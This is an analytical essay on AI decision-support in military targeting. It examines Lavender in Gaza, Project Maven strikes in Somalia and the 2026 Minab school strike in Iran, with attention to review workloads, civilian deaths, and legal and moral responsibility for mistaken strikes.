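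Cox, a former US judge advocate, made a similar objection in a comment on Elliott's essay. He warned that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed, and said that having a lawyer read every target file is best practice when feasible but isn't always possible. He had taken part in thousands of these reviews, and said that several times his concerns had prevented a mistake that would have killed or injured civilians. This is rare testimony that review stops wrongful strikes, but it is one lawyer's recollection from late in the war in Afghanistan, where he worked at a much slower pace than in Gaza.

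### What remains unproved

Evidence that has emerged since 2024 has not settled the dispute. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83% of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces up to May 2025 were civilians.

That figure is very informative about the war's effect on civilians, but it isn't a measure of Lavender's error rate. If every strike killed the intended fighter and five of his neighbours, civilians would make up 83% of the dead even though nobody had misidentified a target. The figure also covers the whole war, including attacks that may not have involved Lavender.

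Investigators can't determine how well the reviewers performed without knowing which names they approved and rejected, what else anyone checked before each strike, and who the listed people really were. Without that information, the officers' claims are serious allegations about how some staff worked, but they don't establish how the army reviewed all its targets.

### How long proper checks would take

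Vision of Humanity says US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. Checking that many at 20 seconds each would take 5.6 reviewer-hours, which one person could finish in a day. At half an hour each, it would take 500 reviewer-hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. The half-hour is only an illustration, and some targets would need much longer.

The same 42 people could spend half an hour on every name on a list of 37,000 in 37 days. If 3,700 names were wrong and the reviewers caught 80% of them, they would remove 2,960 people from the list, spending about six hours of review for each person removed. Some of the checks would go out of date, and the army would need reviewers who could interpret the intelligence. Even so, this seems manageable for an army fighting a long war.

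The officer's description also suggests that the list was short enough to allow longer checks. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, checking each for 20 seconds took 20 minutes in total. The officer may have had other urgent work, but commanders decided how many people to assign to the list and what they had to examine.

Elliott does a similar calculation for lawyers. Israel's air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, based on Mimran's estimate that the responsible command had at most about 50. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed the strikes diligently.

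His figures would give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as the reported check of a name. That might be enough time to answer a straightforward legal question, but not to reconstruct the intelligence behind a doubtful identification, which lawyers don't usually do. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war, so targets weren't necessarily reviewed at the rate they were struck.

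Elliott's reply to Cox is more convincing than his arithmetic. Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October 2023, so the main immediate threat to its forces came from rockets. The 3,600 targets can't all have been active launch sites, and commanders could have waited for a longer check of those that weren't.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, examines what happened to civilians in Somalia before and after December 2017. That month, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at a Somali airbase used by US special forces. The targeting software, a forerunner of today's Maven Smart System, detected people, vehicles and other objects in drone video.

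The number of strikes that involved Maven is classified, so Shabibi compared all the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of the software's introduction. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
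|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also acknowledged that other factors contributed to the increase in civilian deaths.

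Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes would therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. The rates "1 in 7" and "more than 1 in 5" correspond to roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the later count was exactly 31, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four with no change in the underlying risk. Monitors may also have learned of a larger share of the casualties once they paid more attention to Somalia.

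### Whether Maven caused the increase

In spring 2017, several months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia by declaring part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to threaten the United States. Other agencies did less vetting, and lower-level commanders could approve strikes.

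The timing suggests that these changes explain much of the rise. Amnesty International, cited by SpaceWar, counted 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. Both counts average just under four strikes a month, so the pace hardly changed in the first full year after Maven arrived.

The pace did jump at the start of 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Maven may have contributed by then, since staff can take a long time to learn to use new software well. But the pace soon slowed, and *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties*, published that April, put the year's total so far at only 28.

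Maven's performance at the time gives some reason for concern. According to Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the first models were trained on drone footage from there. They also don't show how many civilians the software misidentified as fighters, since low accuracy can come from missing vehicles as well as from detecting ones that aren't there.

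People still made serious mistakes of their own. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival, a US drone strike near the town of El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a special operations team had watched live video of everyone who entered their pickup truck and mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. The team was working under the looser rules, and the Pentagon's investigators found that the team had followed standard procedures.

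The study therefore can't separate the software's effect from the effects of new rules and more strikes, and it can't rule out that the software prevented some civilian deaths. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 civilian deaths and Maven had prevented 21 of them, Airwars would still have counted 79.

### How the US military responded

The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quoted contained no figures for Somalia.

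The military has long disputed the underlying casualty counts. In February 2020 its Africa command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, the mother and daughter killed near El Buur. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The command did not necessarily accept these reports, but it knew of many more alleged casualties than it acknowledged.

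A later case in Iraq shows why a better study would be difficult. Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a civilian whom the US military admitted killing unintentionally in its strikes of February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that Maven helped to identify targets for those strikes. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that staff had used AI at any point in targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If that is true, neither the military nor anyone else can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't.

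### How volume changes review

When a list grows faster than the number of reviewers, commanders may test a sample and approve the rest. Sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate, set a threshold or decide whether to use a system, but it leaves most of the errors on the list. If staff sample 300 of 37,000 names and find that 30 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, and removing those 30 leaves about 3,670 wrong names. Approving the whole list on that basis would fit poorly with the duty to verify, which also applies to the people outside the sample.

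Commanders can also keep individual checks but shorten them. With 500 reviewer-hours a day, staff have half an hour for each of 1,000 targets but only three minutes for each of 10,000. Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said last year that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss possible targets. If all 1,000 were recommendations to strike, spending half an hour on each would require 500 reviewers working at once. When software recommends targets faster than staff can check them, commanders choose whether the unchecked targets wait for review.

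A long queue also makes it harder to refuse a target. Suppose a reviewer can approve a name in 20 seconds but has to spend ten minutes explaining a refusal. Approving 60 names takes 20 minutes, while refusing six brings the total to 78. The extra time puts pressure on her to approve, even if nobody criticises her refusals. An army could reduce this pressure by requiring a written reason for approvals too, or by judging reviewers on something other than how many targets they clear.

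The Lieber Institute commentary *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers optimise targeting systems for finding and nominating targets, not for reducing civilian harm. The high volume of targets is therefore partly a result of what armies ask developers to build. The image-recognition methods used to find targets could also help staff look for signs of children or a clinic.

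How much civilian harm to accept is a decision for commanders and governments. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 operations by the US and its partners between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. It used Airwars' data, so it doesn't independently confirm the Somalia figures, but it covers many years before Maven existed.

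During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, said that he and his two friends, who were both killed, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly treated as a threat, though they might never have attacked it without the software.

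In Gaza, the reported decision to attack people at home could have caused more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 listed men at home, 100 of them wrongly listed, and each strike kills the man and four relatives. The strikes kill 4,000 relatives and 100 wrongly listed men, or 4,100 civilians in total. A perfect check of the list would stop 100 strikes and save 500 civilians. Attacking each man when he was alone would save all 4,000 relatives, even if the errors stayed in the list.

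## The Minab school strike, check by check

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed the building as one of the Guard's naval facilities. Unlike the attacks in Kunduz and Kabul, this was a planned strike on a fixed building, so staff could use the full sequence of checks to catch the mistake.

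The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. Most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's two main reports, as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September.

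### What is known and what rests on unnamed officials

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Allam reports in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school, and that Iranian state media showed fragments of a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have these missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News.

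Satellite images show that the school and the base formed one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reports that builders had apparently finished the walls by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report, says images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard.

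What happened inside the American targeting process is less certain. Bloomberg, CNN, Reuters and The New York Times reported that outdated intelligence played a part, but their sources may have overlapped. An official may also have reasons to blame a database, a contractor or another office. Zee News and the Hindustan Times also reported that investigators had found too much reliance on AI, but both were summarising Bloomberg, so they don't confirm it independently.

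### How many people died

The US government has not confirmed a death toll, and Iranian sources give different figures. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, published in November, reports 168 dead but also cites the Minab prosecutor's later count of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a higher figure from Iranian officials.

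| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in the Tehran Times | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg in September, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Bloomberg in June, in the Los Angeles Times | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Not given separately |
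| Iranian state media, in Straight Arrow News | At least 182 | At least 168 |

Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the number 168. The Tehran Times gives it as the total death toll, while Iranian state media reportedly counted 168 children and another 14 teachers. If somebody mistook the total for a count of children, adding the teachers again would have produced 182. The prosecutor's count is later and more detailed. Amnesty's figures match it, although Amnesty may have relied on the same records. All the figures are consistent with more than 150 deaths, including at least 120 children.

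In March the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). She also questioned why dozens of boys would have been in a girls' school. The prosecutor's count includes 73 boys and 47 girls. If that count is right, the school taught both boys and girls.

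### The correction that never reached the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the Pentagon's main database of foreign installations, known as MIDB. It dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to update it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, will automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

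In 2019 an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a separate digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times, that tool had no link to MIDB, and nobody passed the information to commanders. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

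If these accounts are right, a human reviewer noticed the problem seven years before the strike. Such a discovery helps only if the correction reaches the people who build target lists. Suppose analysts notice 80% of the sites that have changed use, but only half of their remarks reach the database. The process then corrects 40% of the errors, even though a test of the analysts alone would show that they catch 80%.

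The Pentagon had dealt with old target records before. A former senior intelligence official said that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical information on several thousand targets there took more than a year.

The weakness of MIDB also affects the no-strike list. Under Pentagon doctrine, the database holds both the country's target lists and its no-strike lists, so staff who checked the Minab building against the no-strike list were probably comparing two parts of the same database. If an entry classed the building as a naval facility, nobody would have a reason to add it to the no-strike list as a school, and the check could easily miss the mistake.

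### How the building reached the first day's list

In late February the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming air attack, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. They did not make clear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from staff.

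Before the first day's strikes on more than 1,000 targets, Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times. Part of this work is deciding whether each target fits the operation's aims. A building recorded as a naval facility fits the aim of crippling the Guard's navy however long someone considers it, so the shorter time mattered only if staff would have used the extra hours to look for evidence beyond the record.

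The normal checks on civilian harm would also have started from that record. An analyst who believed the building was a naval facility would not have counted 120 pupils in the collateral damage estimate. The site was probably on the kind of list that military lawyers examine, and experts told Albergotti that officials would have removed a target identified as a school. But a lawyer who read only the existing entry would not have learned that the site was a school.

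A civilian-harm team might have discovered the error because its members map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess who is likely to be there. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders or planners had decided not to involve the team. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials didn't know whether a review would have been enough. That would have depended on whether the team looked at current images and public sources or relied on the same database.

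### Warnings and the last reviews

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting system contained warnings that some Iranian target records were years out of date and needed another check. Antena 3 reports that a senior officer had to approve such a target before staff could add it to the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

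Analysts were trying to update records on thousands of targets before the war. They prioritised mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and had updated most of these records by the time the bombing began. Many of the remaining entries were more than ten years old, including the one for the Guard's site next to the school.

This priority made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. The analysts' approach reduced the risk of missing a launcher more than the risk of bombing a former barracks.

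A warning that a record is old does not show what, if anything, is wrong with it, and most old records may still be right. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, and the only errors are ten among those 400. A commander who ignored a single warning would be right 97.5% of the time, but ignoring all 400 would let all ten errors through. Reviewing each marked target for half an hour would take 200 hours, which 25 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. The real work could take much longer if analysts needed new satellite images, but commanders could also have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list, though they would have lost some surprise.

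Commanders can also ask for vetting, in which officials consider any disagreements about what a target is and any new images. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. If the Minab site was among them, officials should have found the analyst's remark or the new walls.

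Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone in the last review, a day or two before the strike, had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images of Minab.

The people who launched the missiles had little chance of noticing the mistake. A Tomahawk crew fires from far away at coordinates supplied by others. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reports that Central Command created those coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, but the crew had no view of the yard that would have let them see children there and hold fire.

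### Whether to blame the people or the software

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti said AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared the images or searched the internet. That may be true, but software can prevent such an error only if people set it up to run the search and act on the result.

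Critics saw the strike as a warning about the Pentagon's use of AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the accounts from officials describe staff who used software to handle targets and relied on it too heavily, and none describes a weapon that chose its own target.

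Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. If they took the lack of an alert as a sign that a target was sound, they made an error of omission, which can happen even when the software gives no bad advice.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has the main responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. (Palantir has since added tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target.)

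These explanations are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, Maven may have processed it as designed, and staff may have trusted Maven to find a problem it was not built to find. Palantir's statement answers the charge that its software malfunctioned, but not that people relied on it too much. The company's responsibility would depend partly on what its employees and training materials led users to expect.

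CNN's report complicates this account, because it would be odd for staff to wait for an alert that the targeting system already contained. The warnings may have been in a different system from Maven. Or a senior officer may have approved the targets before other staff saw them, so nothing seemed unresolved. One of the accounts may also be wrong. If commanders knowingly approved targets with old records, better software alerts alone would not have stopped them.

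### Whether another reviewer would have helped

A reviewer who sees only the data that the system used cannot detect an error in that data unless it is inconsistent or visibly old. Suppose five reviewers read only the database entry and each rejects 2% of targets, whether or not the entry is right. Because they approve right and wrong entries at the same rate, their five approvals leave the odds of an error unchanged. If a sixth reviewer checks a current satellite image and rejects 90% of the wrong targets and 2% of the correct ones, her approval cuts the odds of an error to about a tenth of what they were.

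Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. But The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, which would be from about 2019. By then the walls were finished and the playground markings were visible, so if the date is right, even the old images showed signs of a school. Staff may not have opened them, or may have looked at the building and trusted the label.

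So the reviewers probably had a chance of catching the error, even if the database entry looked normal. A current image or an internet search could have exposed it, and the warning that CNN's sources described would have shown commanders where to look. Adding another person to approve the same file would have helped much less.

Like the earlier American attacks, the strike can't show how often reviewers catch such mistakes, because the public doesn't know how many other wrong entries reviewers removed or missed.

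### What the US government has said

Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran" and gave no evidence. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The White House has since repeated that the United States does not target civilians. That is a denial that the United States deliberately attacked a school, but the targeting process could have failed without anyone intending to hit one.

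Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Ali. An active base could be a lawful target without making the school one, so this doesn't explain why the missiles hit the school. In June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us," but also told reporters that "mistakes are made," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

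Official investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They submitted their report in April, a source told Bloomberg, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon continued to say publicly that the investigation was ongoing. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest, but nobody had made a final decision.

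Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Even if the House wording becomes law, the 30 days will not begin while the Pentagon can say the investigation is unfinished.

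## Who answers for an approved strike that was wrong

If the Pentagon publishes its report on the Minab strike, the public may learn who approved the target. But whether anyone owes compensation, loses a job or goes to prison depends mostly on what the people involved knew and what they had a duty to find out.

### A state, a commander and his subordinates

Suppose staff mistook a tax office for a command post, and the strike killed the clerks inside. The attacking country can be responsible even if nobody in its army committed a crime. International law treats the acts of armed forces as acts of their state, and a state that breaks the law of war owes reparation, usually money. States sometimes pay without admitting a breach. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, in a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International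 Court of Justice.

An honest mistake complicates even this kind of responsibility. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that a target must actually be a military objective, but that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. Failing to verify the target is a separate violation. Lawyers for the two countries would therefore argue over whether staff did everything feasible to find out what the building was.

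A commander can be criminally liable for his own order only if he had a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. The commander in the example meant to hit the building, but he thought it was a headquarters. On Just Security's reading, he would not be guilty even if he had been grossly negligent about what the building was.

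Under the Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about his forces' crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. (Just Security describes a stricter test, under which he must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors.) Under this rule, a careless commander is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An analyst who honestly believed the software's score committed no crime that the commander could have prevented, and the software can't commit one.

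### Why an honest mistake may be nobody's crime

In the tax-office case, the analyst confirmed a score of 92, the legal adviser found the strike lawful on the facts in the folder, and the commander approved it. All three meant to attack a headquarters. Lawyers can be guilty of war crimes. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, who ran the German high command's legal department, for helping to draft criminal orders, which is very different from giving honest advice based on false information.

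The army may still have broken its duty to take precautions. The law of war requires staff to do everything feasible to verify a target, but the International Criminal Court can't convict them just for doing less. Rona (2026) recalls in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters of the Rome Statute deliberately left out a crime of failing to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague. He was a Red Cross lawyer at the time and helped draft the document that defines the elements of the court's crimes.

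A gross failure to verify a target can help to prove a different crime because, as Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), it can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A commander who reads a warning that a target record is ten years old and approves the strike anyway may be reckless, while one who never wonders whether the record is out of date is negligent.

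Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it in the Galić case for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

Approving targets in bulk makes recklessness harder to judge. A commander who approves 400 targets with old records, knowing that about ten are wrong, can be sure of hitting some wrong buildings. But if prosecutors charged him over only one of them, such as a tax office, he could truthfully say that it was very probably a lawful target given what he knew when he approved it. It would be perverse if he gained a better defence by approving more doubtful targets at once, so a court would do better to judge his decision to approve the whole list unchecked.

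Other charges may be possible under American law. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act already covers a failure to take precautions, because it incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't mention schools. Rona thinks a school could count, but courts usually interpret criminal laws narrowly.

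Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. They would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian intelligence analyst or the defense secretary.

Past mistaken strikes have mostly led to penalties short of criminal charges, or to none. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) notes that the Minab inquiry became a "15-6" investigation, a formal military process that can lead to disciplinary sanctions.

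### What the UN mission concluded

On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February: the Minab strike and one that hit a sports centre in the southern city of Lamerd. The UN Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video.

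"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't binding. The mission also acknowledged that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed its own investigation (quoted in *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, Opinio Juris, 2026).

The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, which ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from an attack on the base. It also found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school, with no evidence of military use. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the investigators considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence. They wrote that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking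 a civilian object" and acted recklessly. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a further passage in which the mission treats this recklessness as enough to make the attack wilful.

The mission identified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. A missile aimed at one chosen building doesn't fit that description well, and Rona had observed in March that the charge normally applies when an attacker is indifferent to what will be struck. The mission's finding makes most sense if an attacker who doesn't check what a building is counts as indifferent. But that reading has to be limited to reckless failures to check, or every mistaken precision strike would become a war crime.

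Recklessness is also the hardest part to prove from outside. Satellite images show what American staff could have seen, but not whether any of them thought about the risk. CNN's report that senior commanders approved targets despite warnings about old records would be better evidence, if accurate. The Straits Times reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who spoke to American reporters had blamed an outdated database entry. Both accounts could be true, but investigators would need to know which information persuaded the people who approved the strike.

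The quoted findings attribute awareness of the risk to "the US", not to a particular officer. An analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, and commanders reportedly saw warnings about old records in 2026, but no one person may have known both. It may be fair to judge a state by the combined knowledge of different people, but a criminal court would have to find that one defendant was aware of the risk.

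The Lamerd finding depends less on a mistaken identification. According to The Korea Times, the mission said Precision Strike Missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, and that 22 civilians died. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the attack was indiscriminate "irrespective of the intended target". If so, a reviewer who correctly identified a military target there would still have had to object to the weapon. US Central Command denies launching any strikes into Lamerd that day.

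White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the report, saying that the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council. Neither reply, as quoted, addresses the evidence about the school.

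Some lawyers who do not defend the war also had doubts. The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing, although it says the United States, Israel and Iran undoubtedly all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case.

A trial is unlikely soon. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that could also expose its own officials to prosecution, since the same mission accuses them of crimes against humanity. Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration. He notes, however, that a later administration could bring charges at any time, because the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty when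 a war crime causes death.

### The responsibility gap

Long before armies used software to build target lists, philosophers asked whether machines could cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. The makers of these machines can't fully predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and a machine can't take the blame itself.

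In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that this could happen, or the commander, who can't control which target the weapon chooses, and that punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

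With a decision-support system, a person approves each strike, but this doesn't solve the problem if she could not have discovered the error. Blaming her would then be no fairer than blaming Sparrow's commander. In the tax-office case, the analyst didn't choose the features behind the score, the legal adviser saw only the folder, the commander trusted both of them, and the engineers may never have heard of the town.

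Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate their design. People similarly accept that if a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented flood, there may be nobody to blame, and it doesn't follow that building bridges is wrong.

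On this approach, blame depends largely on what the army did before the strike. If it had set a strict limit on wrong targets, tested the system in similar towns and confirmed that it met the limit, the clerks' deaths might be an accident. If nobody had measured the error rate, the people who put the system into service would be at fault, even though they never saw the folder.

Blame was also hard to assign before machines could learn. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands", which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to tell who is responsible. The critics seem right that someone is usually morally at fault, because somebody decided to skip a check or use an untested system. But those decisions often fall short of a crime, so the gap in criminal law remains.

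### Blame for the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicts a different injustice, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator, who protects the technological system by taking the blame, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the light to mean it was shut. It was easy to blame them for misreading the plant's condition, even though the panel was misleading.

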